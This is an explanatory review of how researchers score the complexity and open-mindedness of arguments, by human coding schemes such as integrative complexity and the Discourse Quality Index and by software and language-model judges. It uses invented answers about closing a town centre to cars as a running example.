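High scores are uncommon in the practice material. Of the 80 paragraphs, 54 score 3 or lower, two score 6 and none scores 7. The university's trainers chose these paragraphs because they are hard to score, so they aren't a sample of ordinary writing. Still, researchers who hope an aid will lift people to the top of the scale are probably too optimistic.

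### Scoring the resident's answers

The following scores are illustrative, and other coders might move some of them by a point.

| Answer | Own-side + other-side reasons | Complexity | Main reason for the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2+0 | 1 | Two reasons for one opinion, with no qualification |
| B | 2+2 | 2 | Mentions another view without granting that it has merit |
| C | 2+2 | 5 | Weighs gains against costs and proposes a way to combine them |

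Both reasons in answer A only support "I'm against it". *Integrative and syntactic complexity's role in decision-making under uncertainty* gives an even simpler example of a score of 1, in which someone chose a blue ball because it seemed safest.

Answer B gives twice as many reasons as answer A but scores only one point higher. According to Suedfeld and colleagues, a passage counts as differentiated if it refers to different characteristics or viewpoints and treats at least two of them as legitimate. In answer B, the resident reports what supporters say about air and safety, but she doesn't say whether she believes them or whether cleaner air would matter to her if they were right. If she had written "Supporters have a point that the air would be cleaner", a coder could give her a 3.

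This fine distinction depends on a few words, and coders don't always apply it strictly. In one of the university's practice paragraphs, a writer contrasts what "a bourgeois would say" with his own experience, and the guidelines count this as one of the differentiations that earn the paragraph a 3. A coder who followed that example could justify giving answer B a 3.

Answer C scores much higher because the resident accepts that the benefits are real and weighs them against the harms. An explicit trade-off like this is a standard way to earn a 5. A stricter coder might give it a 4, because permits would help people who can't walk far but wouldn't obviously help the shops, so the resident hasn't connected all the parts of her answer.

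To score 6 or 7, she would have to explain what the trade-off depends on. She might write that shops lose little trade from a closure where buses are good and a lot where they are poor. The town should therefore, she might argue, restrict cars one street at a time as the buses improve, and keep checking both trade and air quality. This answer gives a rule for when the two aims conflict.

### Training and agreement

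Learning to score this way takes much longer than learning to count reasons. Coders traditionally attended a workshop of several days to two weeks, where they argued over difficult passages with an experienced scorer. Suedfeld's laboratory later put its materials online. The University of British Columbia's *Integrative Complexity Training READ ME!* tells new coders to read the manual, work through the practice sets and then take a standard test alone.

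To qualify, a coder must produce scores that correlate with an expert's at 0.85 or higher, though Suedfeld and colleagues also accept 85% agreement. The standard is hard to meet without repeated practice and feedback. By 2003, several people had qualified by studying the manual instead of attending a workshop, but Suedfeld and colleagues did not yet know whether this would work generally.

Qualified coders seem to roughly meet this standard in real projects. Tetlock had three trained scorers rate ten passages from each of 89 members of parliament, and their scores correlated at 0.84 on average, which is good agreement for a scale that depends so heavily on interpretation. The scorers settled their remaining disagreements by discussion. But a correlation can be high even when one coder consistently gives higher scores than another. This would distort the results if, say, one coder scored all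 the answers from before a conversation with a chatbot and another scored all those from after it.

Experts also disagree about individual passages. The guidelines give two acceptable scores for two of the 80 practice paragraphs. One was listed for years as a 3, until people at a workshop in May 2000 decided that its last sentence hinted at an overarching scheme and that a 4 was also acceptable.

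Coders may also read their own views into a text. The guidelines give a score of 1 to a passage containing the words "There is no doubt", and advise anyone who wants to give it a 2 to check that their own thoughts on the topic aren't interfering. Suedfeld and colleagues accept that a coder's reaction to the content may affect her scores. Researchers can hide a passage's author but not its argument, so a coder who wants the centre closed may be quicker to see subtlety in what a neighbour writes if the neighbour agrees with her.

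Long-windedness is less of a worry, because although complexity scores rise with the number of words, the length of sentences and the use of long words, these account for only a small part of the variation. In Tetlock's interviews, the length of a passage correlated with its score at 0.16, so the two shared less than 3% of their variation. Complexity scores correlate moderately with intelligence, depending on the group and the IQ test. Studies of university students have found only a modest correlation with verbal ability, but students vary less in ability than the population does, which tends to shrink such correlations.

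### Conflict between values

Tetlock's value pluralism model tries to explain what it is about a situation that prompts complexity. He developed the model to account for why some politicians, including American senators, speak more complexly than others. It assumes that people deal with conflicts between their values in the least demanding way they can.

Suppose an issue sets two values against each other. If the resident cares a great deal about local shops and very little about air quality, she can tell herself that the air is fine or dwell on how much the shops matter, and neither requires complex thought. If she cares strongly and roughly equally about both, she can't convincingly dismiss either. She has to work out how a closure would affect each of them, which is differentiation, and then find some way to balance or combine them, which is integration.

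Both conditions matter, because two values that a person holds equally but weakly would put her under little pressure. The model doesn't predict that people with one set of politics will reason more complexly about every issue, since different issues put different values in conflict.

Suedfeld and colleagues describe a laboratory study by Tetlock that tested this prediction. Moderate liberals who valued both equality and their own prosperity gave their most complex answers when he asked whether they would pay higher taxes to help the poor. Moderate conservatives who valued national defence and their own prosperity gave their most complex answers when he asked about higher taxes for defence. In another experiment, students wrote about how two values relate. Their essays were more complex when they had rated the values as highly conflicting (for example, protecting the environment and economic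 growth) than when they saw little conflict (for example, economic growth and preserving human life).

The first study is the stronger evidence because each group's answers were most complex on the question that touched its own values. In the second, part of the difference may come from the assignment, since it is hard to write about how the environment and growth relate without mentioning a trade-off, and coders give points for trade-offs. Researchers have also found that people can handle value conflict with simpler tactics, so it doesn't guarantee complexity.

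The model affects how we should interpret a low score. The resident may have written answer A because she hasn't thought about the issue, or because only one side of it involves anything she values. An aid could raise her score by reminding her that she cares about clean air too, and this would probably be a real improvement. But an aid could also help her realise that her mother's access matters to her far more than anything else at stake. The conflict between her values would then ease, and her next answer might score lower even though she understood her priorities better.

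### Dialectical and elaborative complexity

Weighing two sides is only one way to get a high score. Lucian Conway and colleagues argue in *Two ways to be complex and why they matter* (2008) that the measure is too broad for some purposes, and they divide it into dialectical complexity, which comes from tension between two or more competing perspectives, and elaborative complexity, which comes from developing a single perspective in a complex way. Conway's laboratory has since built software to score both, which it describes on the University of Montana's *Automated Integrative Complexity* page.

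Answer C is dialectical. An elaborative answer might read like this invented one, answer D: "A closure would hurt the shops and cut off people like my mother, and each would make the other worse. As shops shut, people who can't travel lose the few places they can reach. As those people stay at home, more shops shut."

The resident names two distinct harms and explains how each makes the other worse. Mutual influence is a recognised form of integration, so a coder could reasonably give this answer a 5, the same as C. Yet the resident gives no other-side reasons and never suggests that a sensible person could want the centre closed.

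The overall score therefore has much the same weakness as the total in argument repertoire. If people's average complexity score rises after they use a reflection aid, the aid may have helped them see the strength of opposing views or build a more sophisticated case for what they already believed. To tell the two apart, researchers need to score dialectical and elaborative complexity separately, or at least report other-side reasons alongside the overall score.

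Elaborative complexity has some value, but it isn't evidence of open-mindedness. Answer D contains an insight about how shops and residents depend on each other, and the council ought to hear it.

### Why a good argument can score 1

The psychologists who developed the measure have never claimed that higher scores are better. Suedfeld and colleagues call complexity "normatively neutral", meaning it is unrelated to whether a decision is moral or correct. Tetlock observes that Karl Marx and Adam Smith both wrote highly complex arguments for opposite economic systems, so at least one of them must have been badly wrong about something important.

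The example passages that Suedfeld and colleagues print support this. Their example of a 5 is a promise that acting on global warming will bring both more jobs and a cleaner environment. It gets the score because it joins two goals, and the coder doesn't ask whether the economics are right. Their example of a 7 is a prediction that a party discussion will improve the party's work, correct imbalances and deepen its understanding of the economic laws of socialism. A coder who thinks these laws don't exist would still have to give it a 7.

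A firm view can also score 1 and be entirely justified. An engineer might write, "The bridge into the centre has cracked and could collapse. We must close it to cars today." She considers only one dimension, safety, and allows no exceptions, so she scores 1. She is right to do so, because no reason for keeping the bridge open comes close to outweighing a collapse. If she added that shopkeepers had reasonable grounds to want it open for another week, she could score 3, but her advice would be no better. The coder also can't tell from her two sentences whether she spent days ruling out alternatives before writing them.

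Complex thinking can also be a disadvantage, because it takes time and effort that people could use for other problems and can draw their attention from crucial information to trivial details. Suedfeld and colleagues argue that a plain, unequivocal response is sometimes the best way to deal with a stubborn or hostile opponent. Their historical examples include the abolitionists who demanded an end to slavery whatever the consequences, and Winston Churchill's opposition to Neville Chamberlain's more complex policy towards Nazi Germany. These cases show that a low score isn't necessarily a mistake, but they can't be used to estimate how often a simpler approach is better, because they were chosen on the basis that most people now think the simpler side was right.

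## Coding how people treat opposing views

In answer B, the resident mentions the supporters' reasons without granting them any merit. She could also grant an opposing reason some merit, state it as its supporters would, let it change her conclusion, or explain why it is wrong. A person may do one of these without the others, such as conceding that the other side has "some good points" without knowing what they are. Counting other-side reasons doesn't capture these differences, so researchers use other schemes to code them.

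### The Discourse Quality Index

The Discourse Quality Index (DQI) is a coding scheme that scores contributions to a discussion on justification, respect and constructiveness. Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues (2003), in *Measuring Political Deliberation*, demonstrated it on a parliamentary debate. They based it on the discourse ethics of the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who holds that a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect accepts its consequences. In his view, people should arrive at such norms by giving and criticising reasons, and everyone should be free to take part. Participants should justify their demands, consider the common good, respect one another and look for solutions all sides can accept. Habermas also requires sincerity, but Steenbergen and colleagues left it out because coders can't observe what a speaker really wants.

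The coder scores one speech at a time in seven categories, and scores only the parts that contain a demand, meaning a proposal about what should or shouldn't be done.

| Category | Lowest code | Highest code |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | 0: an interruption disturbs the speaker | 1: the speaker can take part normally |
| Level of justification | 0: no reason | 3: two or more complete justifications |
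| Content of justification | 0: appeals to group interests | 2: appeals to the common good |
| Respect for the groups a policy would help | 0: only negative remarks | 2: at least one positive remark |
| Respect for others' demands | 0: only negative remarks | 2: at least one positive remark |
| Respect for counterarguments | 0: ignores them | 3: explicitly values them |
| Constructive politics | 0: holds to a fixed position | 2: proposes a compromise that fits the agenda |

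For level of justification, a speaker gets a 1 for giving a reason without linking it to the demand, a 2 for linking one reason to the demand, and a 3 for giving two complete justifications, even if both support the same demand. The top score therefore depends partly on how many reasons speakers give for their own side.

The codes for counterarguments are the most relevant here. Steenbergen and colleagues illustrate them with a House of Commons debate on women's issues in February 1998:

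- 0 (ignored): A Conservative suggested that women's position had improved under Conservative governments. The Labour speaker replied only that she saw no reason for complacency.
- 1 (included but degraded): A Conservative answered an argument for positive action with a jibe about Labour's women-only shortlists.
- 2 (included, neutral): A speaker responded to an objection with "I hear what the hon. Lady says".
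- 3 (included and valued): The minister, Harriet Harman, told a critic of her pension plans that she had raised "an important issue", which a review was discussing with actuaries.

One positive remark is enough for a 3, the top code, even if the speaker also attacks the opposing argument. Harman, for example, got a 3 without saying whether her critic was right. The scale therefore measures how courteously people acknowledge an objection more than how well they deal with it.

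Two of the paper's authors coded the 56 relevant speeches in this debate and agreed on 461 of 504 judgements, or about 91%. Cohen's kappa was 0.84 for respect for demands and 0.62 for level of justification, but only 0.56 for respect for counterarguments. Both coders thought the counterargument category applied in just five speeches, so this debate provides very little evidence about whether coders can tell its levels apart. Coders who hadn't helped design the scheme might agree less often.

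If the categories are combined into one score, that score could rise while people became ruder about what their opponents wanted. Level of justification, appeals to the common good and respect for groups rose and fell together, with an average correlation of 0.79, and Steenbergen and colleagues combine them into an index. But in the nine speeches where they could compare five categories, respect for others' demands correlated negatively with the other four. Nine speeches are too few to establish a pattern, and the researchers suggest that Britain's competitive party system may explain the negative correlations.

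Researchers have also not established thresholds for high and low deliberative quality, as Bächtiger and Lindell note. Li and colleagues, who scored their chatbot trial on the same kinds of dimensions, can therefore show that some groups did better than others, but not that any group deliberated well.

### A scheme for citizens' conversations

Members of the public wander off the subject, tell stories and change topic mid-sentence, which makes their conversations harder to code than speeches. Stromer-Galley (2007), in *Measuring Deliberation's Content*, designed a scheme for such talk and tried it on 23 online groups in Pittsburgh, who spoke through microphones about what the city should do with its half-empty schools. Because a turn could last three minutes, coders divided turns into "thoughts", each expressing an idea on a single topic.

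Stromer-Galley codes six elements: reasoned opinion, sources cited, disagreement, equality of participation, staying on topic, and engagement with other participants. For reasoned opinion, a coder records whether the speaker elaborates on an opinion, such as with a reason, an example or a story. The coder doesn't judge the quality of the reasons or count them, because Stromer-Galley found it very difficult to count reasons in open conversation. This simplification probably helped the coders agree, and kappa for elaboration was 0.86.

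The groups look good on some elements and poor on others. Participants elaborated on 84% of their opinions and responded to a previous speaker in 83% of their turns. But they expressed disagreement in only 5.6% of their thoughts about the schools, and 59% of the talk was off topic. They also drew on personal stories more often than on the organisers' briefing documents.

Stromer-Galley's scheme has no category for respect or for how a speaker handles a counterargument. Someone who says "I disagree, because my son's school would close" has elaborated, disagreed and responded, and would get the same codes if she had first explained her opponent's case fairly. The scheme can show whether people were talking to each other and giving reasons, which the DQI partly assumes in a parliament, but it shows much less about whether anyone took an opposing reason seriously.

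### Refuting, weighing and combining

Researchers who study argumentative writing look more closely at how a writer uses the reasons on both sides to reach a conclusion. *Putting the pieces together* (Nussbaum, Winsor and colleagues, 2007) calls this argument–counterargument integration and distinguishes three strategies. A writer can refute the arguments on one side, explain why one side outweighs the other, or synthesise the two. A synthesis might be a creative solution that keeps the benefits and reduces the harms, or a conclusion that the answer depends on circumstances.

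In Nussbaum's earlier work on essays, students used synthesis the most of the three strategies and weighing the least. He attributes the low use of weighing to the number of separate points a writer has to keep in mind while doing it. But the most common result was what he calls pseudo-integration, in which students picked the side they felt was strongest without giving a convincing reason or answering the counterarguments. These essays can contain many reasons for the other side, so they may score well on argument repertoire.

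Nussbaum and colleagues tested a worksheet meant to prevent this. Students list the arguments for each side in separate columns, then write an integrated conclusion in a V at the bottom, guided by questions about which side is stronger and whether a compromise exists. The study involved 87 trainee teachers in two sections of an online course, one of which used the worksheet. Both sections discussed three issues, including whether effort should count towards grades. Coders counted arguments, counterarguments, compromises and creative solutions, and noted whether students changed their opinions.

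The section with the worksheet averaged 0.71 compromises, compared with 0.47 in the other section, a difference of about half a standard deviation. It also averaged more counterarguments (2.56 compared with 2.10), but this difference was not statistically significant. A researcher who counted only reasons could have concluded that the worksheet had no effect.

However, the result doesn't show that the worksheet alone improved the students' reasoning. The two sections had different instructors, and the paper's first author taught the one that used the worksheet. After the first discussion, he told students not to ignore important counterarguments and added more questions to the worksheet. The share of his students who changed their opinions then rose from 6% to about half, while nobody in the other section ever changed theirs. His students had good reason to think he wanted balanced conclusions,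 so some may have given them for that reason.

Students who compromised were also more likely to change their opinions (27.5% compared with 8.3%). Nussbaum and colleagues had predicted this because they expected integration to change students' opinions. But the two codes overlap, since a student who starts on one side and ends with "it depends" counts as having both compromised and changed her opinion.

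A better test is whether people still integrate both sides on a new topic without help. Nussbaum and Putney (2020), in *Learning to Use Benefit-Cost Arguments*, followed an undergraduate who learned to weigh benefits against costs and then did so spontaneously on a new topic. This is encouraging, but he had also studied ethical theory and taken part in many ethical discussions, so it is hard to say what made the difference.

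### The ideological Turing test

In all these schemes, the coder decides whether a speaker has represented the other side fairly, whereas the ideological Turing test uses judges who hold the opposing view. The EA Forum's *Ideological Turing test* credits the idea to Bryan Caplan, who proposed in 2011 that people should be able to state an opposing view as clearly and persuasively as its supporters do. The name refers to Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass as a human.

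Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) turned this into a measure in *The Ideological Turing Test*. They recruited 600 people in the UK, 100 from each side of the debates over veganism, Covid-19 vaccines and Brexit. Each person wrote three reasons that someone on their own side might give and three that an opponent might. Another 1,200 people then rated how strongly they agreed with these reasons on a seven-point scale, without knowing who had written them. Ten raters from each side saw each reason.

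An imitation passed the absolute test if a genuine holder of the view chose "agree" or "strongly agree". It passed the relative test if its rating was at least as high as the average rating for reasons written by genuine holders, rounded to the nearest point on the scale.

| Writer's real position | Passed the absolute test | Passed the relative test |
|---|---|---|
| Vegan | 32% | 71% |
| Non-vegan | 71% | 71% |
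| Against vaccination | 54% | 54% |
| For vaccination | 49% | 54% |
| For Brexit | 46% | 64% |
| Against Brexit | 44% | 66% |

On the absolute test, vegans seem to understand non-vegans far less well than non-vegans understand them. The gap disappears on the relative test because non-vegans rated even other non-vegans' reasons only 4.49 on average. This rounds to 4, so a vegan's imitation could pass the relative test when a non-vegan neither agreed nor disagreed with it. That standard is easy to meet, so the 71% is less impressive than it looks.

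Brand and colleagues conclude that opponents understand each other well on all three issues, though they accept that readers could find the pass rates disappointing. People pass the test mainly by knowing an opponent's most common reasons. This was deliberate, since participants were asked for what an opponent might say, not the best case an opponent could make.

The raters also never tried to guess which reasons were fake. *Both Democrats and Republicans Can Pass the Ideological Turing Test*, a study closer to the original idea, included this step. Researchers randomly assigned American partisans to write 100 words on why they were Democrats or why they were Republicans, whatever their real party. Readers then tried to tell the real partisans from the pretenders, and members of both parties imitated the other side convincingly.

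People can imitate their opponents without respecting them. A contemptuous writer could pass as an opponent in Brand and colleagues' study because the researchers put the reasons into the first person and removed insults before showing them to raters. One participant wrote that vaccine refusers were "idiots" who expected to become magnetic, but raters saw only a plain statement of the belief about becoming magnetic.

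People who passed tended to think better of their opponents, but on Brexit the difference was small: 38% of those who failed rejected the idea that their opponents were ignorant, compared with 41% of those who passed. On veganism, 44% of those who failed the absolute test rejected the idea that their opponents were immoral, compared with 70% of those who passed. On the relative test, the figures were 56% and 58%. The large gap on the absolute test may arise partly because most of those who passed it were non-vegans, who may judge vegans less harshly than vegans judge them.

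People who said they often discussed the issue with opponents were no more likely to pass. This is surprising, because Price and colleagues found that Americans who met more disagreement could list more reasons. The results may differ because the two studies covered different countries and issues, or because talking to opponents helps people list more reasons without making those reasons more recognisable to the other side.

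### Applying the schemes to the resident's answers

Another invented answer, answer E, shows where the schemes disagree: "I'm against it. The shops will lose trade, and my mother can't walk far. Supporters say the air would be cleaner, but most of our pollution comes from the bypass, and a closure would send more cars along it."

| Answer | Level of justification | Respect for counterarguments | Constructive politics | Integration strategy |
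|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 2 or 3 | 2 | 0 | None |
| C | 3 | 3 | 2 | Synthesis |
| E | 3 | 1 | 0 | Refutation |

Answer B gets at least a 2 for justification because the resident links the closure to lost trade. It gets a 3 if the coder thinks her mother would obviously need a car to reach the centre. She reports the supporters' reasons without comment, which earns a neutral 2 for respect. Answer C gets top marks in all three DQI categories because she accepts that the benefits are real and offers permits as a compromise.

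A coder using Stromer-Galley's scheme would treat all three answers as opinions with elaboration. The ideological Turing test wouldn't separate B from C either, because in both the resident gives cleaner air and safer streets as the reasons for a closure, and most supporters would probably agree with those reasons.

If the resident's facts in answer E are right, she has engaged with the supporters' argument more closely than in answer B, where she only repeats it. But a coder following the DQI would probably give her a 1 for respect, because a single negative statement about a counterargument is enough for that code. Refutation is one of Nussbaum's strategies, but the coders in the trial with trainee teachers counted only compromises and creative solutions as integration, so E would have scored nothing.

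### Why people should look for opposing reasons

The psychologist Jonathan Baron has made the best-known case that people should consider opposing views. He calls his ideal actively open-minded thinking. In *Generality of individual differences in actively open-minded thinking*, Baron and Streicher describe it as a set of standards for thinking in general. A central standard is that people should search fairly for evidence and reasons against the view they favour.

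The argument for this standard is that a one-sided search reveals little. Suppose the resident starts out undecided and looks only for objections to the closure. If she has a 95% chance of finding two decent ones when the closure is a bad idea and a 90% chance when it is a good one, finding them should raise her confidence that it is a bad idea from 50% to only about 51%. Now suppose she instead looks hard for reasons in favour and finds nothing convincing. If the chance of that is 40% when the closure is a bad idea and 10% when it is a good one, her confidence should rise from 50% to 80%. The numbers are invented, but they show why a person who wants to be right should look where she might be proved wrong.

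Many people don't seem to share this standard. In a 1995 study of thinking about abortion, Baron found that people graded one-sided arguments higher than two-sided ones. *Myside bias* describes a similar task, in which participants state their view on abortion among answers to other questions, then grade two one-sided paragraphs (one for each side) and two that cover both sides. Later researchers used arguments that experts had judged about equal in quality, and people still preferred one-sided ones, whichever side they took.

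This preference differs from favouring one's own side. People may believe that a good argument makes a strong case, as a barrister would, and that admitting the other side's points weakens it. The resident may have left the benefits out of answer A for this reason. If so, an aid that teaches her to include them may change her idea of a good answer more than her thinking about cars.

Researchers usually measure actively open-minded thinking with questionnaires that ask whether people agree with statements such as "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness". Brand and colleagues object that few people would want to admit to being closed-minded, and that people may judge their own openness poorly. They also cite a 2020 analysis of a 41-item version, which found no set of items that validly ranked people on a single trait. These are good reasons not to treat the questionnaire as a test of ability.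 They matter less if it is used to find out which standards people endorse, as Baron and Streicher describe it, although people may still give the answer that sounds best.

### Opposing views that deserve little weight

One objection to scoring respect is that some views don't deserve any. Suppose one speaker dismisses the claim that vaccines make people magnetic, and another calls it an important point. The DQI would give the first speaker a 1 for degrading a counterargument and the second a 3, even though the second speaker reasoned worse.

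Steenbergen and colleagues partly anticipate this. In their account of the theory, people owe respect to a demand only as long as they can jointly see it as justified. But the coding rules make no exception for unjustified demands, and adding one would require coders to decide which demands are justified. The scores would then depend on the coders' own politics, which a neutral scheme is meant to prevent.

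Some evidence also suggests that favouring one's own side can reflect good thinking. In three studies that Han, Jayawickreme and Fleeson (2025) summarise in a conference poster, *Myside Bias Can be a Sign of Good Thinking*, people with more intellectual humility and actively open-minded thinking showed stronger myside bias and judged arguments for their own side more accurately. The researchers suggest that these people may have thought the issue through beforehand. That is plausible, but judging their own side's arguments accurately doesn't show that they treated the other side's fairly.

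The best reply to the objection is that fairness applies to how someone searches and answers, so she can still reject what she finds. She can look into the claim about magnetism, discover that it is false, say so bluntly, and still meet Baron's standard. Coders can allow for this by recording separately whether she mentions the opposing reason, whether she answers it with a reason of her own, and whether she is civil about it. Answer E would then get credit for its rebuttal.

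## Scoring by software and language models

Hand coding is so slow that researchers usually score only a small part of the text they have. For one study of American presidents' State of the Union speeches, coders scored 679 paragraphs. Lucian Conway's laboratory later used its own software to score all 18,495 (Conway and colleagues, 2020, *Validating Automated Integrative Complexity*). According to *Towards Qualitative Measurement at Scale* (Bosley, 2024), experts can code rich concepts but cost too much for large collections of text, and software that can process such collections typically measures something simpler.

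The time hand scoring takes matters for trials of reflection aids, which need many participants. If 600 people answer before and after using an aid, and two coders score each answer, the coders produce 2,400 scores. At five minutes each, that is 200 hours of work, plus up to two weeks of training.

### How AutoIC works

Conway's laboratory built AutoIC (Automated Integrative Complexity) to replace this work. It is available free for academic research on the University of Montana page. The program contains more than 3,500 root words and phrases that expert coders associated with complex or simple language. Its developers sorted these into 13 categories by how reliably each one indicates complexity.

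Each passage starts with a score of 1, and the program adds points for the phrases it contains. "On the other hand" adds two points, because people rarely use it without distinguishing two things. As on the human scale, differentiation alone can't raise the score above 3, however many phrases indicate it. A higher score requires phrases that indicate integration, such as "proportional to" or "integrated with".

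The developers chose the phrases largely by hand because their early machine-learning algorithms often worked on one set of texts but failed on another. For example, if one author regularly used "apart from" to separate two aspects of a policy, an algorithm trained on that author's texts would learn to reward the phrase. It would then also reward "I do not wish to be apart from you," which a person would know has nothing to do with complexity.

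Kannan Ambili (2014), in *Automated Scoring of Integrative Complexity Using Machine Learning and Natural Language Processing*, used machine learning to sort passages into low (scores of 1 and 2), medium (3 to 5) and high (6 and 7) categories. Her programs classified 75% to 83% of passages correctly. But a resident who went from listing two views to explaining the trade-off between them would stay in the medium category, so the programs couldn't detect the improvement that many reflection aids aim for.

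Kannan Ambili argues for automation partly because human scorers interpret the same passage differently, whereas a program assigns it a single score. This consistency is an advantage, but a program can also make the same mistake every time.

### Agreement with human coders

In its original paper, the University of Montana team compared AutoIC with human coders on over 1,300 paragraphs from nine datasets. The average correlation was 0.46, so the scores shared about 21% of their variation. The team called the overlap modest and recommended that researchers keep using human coders. On the standard test for new coders, AutoIC reached an alpha (a measure of consistency between scorers) of 0.72. With two scorers, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56, well below the 0.85 a person needs to qualify as a coder.

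Agreement is much better for scores averaged over whole documents, with a mean correlation of 0.82. AutoIC is therefore better suited to comparing politicians with hundreds of paragraphs of text than to scoring a resident's three sentences about cars.

Cruder programs do much worse. Some researchers have used the "analytic thinking" score from Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, a popular program that counts words by category, as a direct measure of integrative complexity. According to Conway and colleagues, this score has a correlation of only 0.14 with expert scores.

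Robertson, Aiello and Quercia (2019), in *The Language of Dialogue Is Complex*, tested AutoIC independently on the 30 passages of the official coding test. It scored 13 of them correctly, but none of the five that should have scored 5 or higher. In a larger set, it correctly identified only one of the twenty passages that should have scored 5. These figures may slightly understate AutoIC's accuracy, because it gives fractional scores and Robertson and colleagues rounded them down, so a 2.9 became a 2. Still, answers B and C differ in the part of the scale where AutoIC is least accurate.

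Robertson and colleagues built a rival program that also uses grammatical features, such as the proportion of adjectives and adverbs. It scored 16 of the 30 passages correctly, but it also failed on all five of the most complex ones. They report an improvement of almost 25% on a measure that combines two kinds of error. But a difference of three passages could easily be due to chance, and AutoIC's errors tended to be smaller.

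### The five validity tests

Conway and colleagues then tested whether AutoIC gives higher scores to texts that ought to be more complex. Fourteen classic works of philosophy, including Plato's *Republic* and Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason*, averaged 2.60, compared with 2.10 for State of the Union speeches and 1.96 for more than 37,000 essays by members of the public about their beliefs.

The second test compared extracts from the philosophers with Donald Trump's side of his three 2016 debates with Hillary Clinton. AutoIC scored the philosophers higher in all 153 comparisons, while Robertson's program did so in only 51. This gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because the comparisons paired 51 extracts with the same three debates and so weren't independent. Robertson's program gives only whole numbers and gave every extract a 3, so it must have scored Trump below 3 in one debate and at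 3 or above in the other two.

Conway and colleagues deliberately made these tests easy. Failure would cast serious doubt on a program's scores, but a program might pass just because it responds to formal, academic prose. The other three tests are more informative because they repeat earlier studies that used human coders.

| Earlier finding | Human coders | AutoIC |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling sessions with smokers who went on to quit were less complex than those with smokers who failed | d = 0.74 | d = 0.39 |
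| Presidents' speeches became less complex over their first term | d = 0.33 | d = 0.06 |
| Conservative public figures spoke less complexly than liberal ones | r = −0.37 | r = −0.12 |

AutoIC's scores showed all three patterns, but much more weakly. One reason may be that AutoIC usually scored different text from the human coders. When Conway and colleagues limited the smoking analysis to the 1,100 paragraphs that people had coded, d rose to 0.77, about the same as in the original study. They couldn't run this check on the presidents. AutoIC's scores also did not reproduce a link between re-election and how a president's complexity changed over the term.

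These results support using AutoIC to look for patterns across large collections of text. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) also applies it to forecasters' explanations, as a benchmark for Explanation Quality Markers, a newer measure based on language models. A small effect in an AutoIC study is hard to interpret because the true effect may be small or the program may have missed much of it.

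### What a list of phrases can miss

Some of the psychologists who had developed the human measure replied to the original paper in *Integrative Complexity Coding Raises Integratively Complex Issues* (Tetlock, Metz and colleagues, 2014). They call AutoIC a major effort, but ask how researchers should decide which is wrong when a program and a coder disagree, since the program may have overestimated a passage's complexity or the coder may have underestimated it. They also ask whether later programs could reduce both kinds of error at once, because making a program stricter about one may worsen the other. They want sharper definitions of the types of differentiation and integration, and clearer guidelines for taking context into account.

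Suppose the resident changes only the wording of answer A. The scores below come from applying AutoIC's published rules to the phrases discussed above, ignoring any other words that might earn points.

| Version | Phrase-based score | Trained coder's score |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm against it. The shops will lose trade, and my mother can't walk far." | 1 | 1 |
| "I'm against it. The shops will lose trade. On the other hand, my mother can't walk far." | 3 | 1 |
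| "I'm against it. The shops will lose trade. On the other hand, my mother can't walk far, and my opposition is proportional to the harm." | Above 3 | 1 |

She has the same two reasons in every version, and both are still against the closure, so "on the other hand" is misleading. A human coder would see this at once, but a program that only searches for the phrase can't. The same problem arises with "however" and other connectives if a program raises the score for them.

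A phrase-based program can also score an answer too low. In answer C, the resident integrates the two sides by suggesting permits that "would keep most of the benefits and reduce the harm". This wording has no obvious technical phrase for integration, so the program could easily score the answer well below the correct 5.

Overestimation is the bigger danger in a trial. Random errors mostly average out in a large sample. But if a chatbot often writes "on the other hand" and its users start doing the same, the errors all go in the same direction, and a larger sample only makes researchers more confident in the wrong result. If 30% of users add the phrase to one-sided answers and each gains two points, the group's average rises by 0.6 points without any change in reasoning. With a standard deviation of one point, that is a d of about 0.6, which most researchers would consider a substantial effect.

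A program may also make errors by scoring passages that human coders would leave out, such as pure description. Robertson and colleagues ran their program on more than 400,000 Reddit posts and comments, and comments in a forum where people answer history questions averaged only 1.47. Many of these comments probably explained what happened, which the program scored as simple thinking.

### Language models as judges

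An LLM judge is a large language model that researchers use to score text against a rubric. It doesn't depend on a fixed list of phrases, so it could in principle detect that "on the other hand" in answer A joins two reasons for the same side. How closely its scores match human scores depends heavily on the task.

Some of the most encouraging results come from counting reasons on a known list. In *Measurement of Critical Thinking*, a 2026 conference paper, students wrote essays using documents that contained 30 arguments for and against a proposal. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 a spreadsheet of the arguments, with sample phrases that coders had found in 213 earlier essays, and asked it which arguments appeared in 25 new ones. The model's counts correlated more closely with those of each of the two human coders than the coders' counts did with each other.

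The model also found consistently more arguments than the coders. The researchers had already identified missed arguments as the coders' main weakness, and they think this explains the difference. That is plausible, but 25 essays is a small sample, and the model could be overcounting despite the high correlation. The researchers recommend the method for tasks where all the possible arguments are known in advance. An open question about the town centre is harder to score this way, since the resident can raise a point that nobody listed.

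*Comparing Zero-Shot Large Language Model Prompting with Human Coding of Theory Concepts* tested several models on student essays about criminology. The models made the fewest errors when deciding whether a student had listed a concept, and the most when deciding whether the student had defined it correctly. The choice of model mattered a lot, but the type of prompt made little difference.

In other work, the set-up has made a large difference. *LLM Raters of Writing and Reasoning* used GPT-4o to score school students' written evaluations of scientific evidence. With a detailed rubric, sample answers and human oversight, kappa was between 0.73 and 0.75, close to the agreement between people. When the researchers removed the context from the prompts and the human oversight, kappa fell to −0.05, which is no better than chance. They made both changes together, so it isn't clear which one caused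 the drop.

*The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (de Wynter and Yuan, 2025) uses 51 debates, 38 between a person and a language model and 13 between two models. Five professional annotators scored the arguments, including whether they had relevant reasons and whether they addressed counterarguments. Four models (GPT-4o, o3-mini, Phi-3.5 MoE and DeepSeek R1) then scored the same transcripts using the same rubric.

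The annotators agreed closely on the arguments, with an average weighted kappa of 0.86. (Weighted kappa treats near misses as less serious than large disagreements.) The models' average agreement with the annotators was 0.3 at best. GPT-4o reached about 0.6 on whether reasons were consistent and relevant, while Phi-3.5 scored 0.0 on several criteria. De Wynter and Yuan describe the models' agreement as near chance, which fits the worst results but not all of them.

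All four models tended to score speakers as giving no reasons when the annotators usually found some, which would be a serious error for anyone measuring argument repertoire. The models were also less consistent than the annotators. The side with the higher score for its arguments was also the model's choice of winner 55% of the time, compared with 73% for people.

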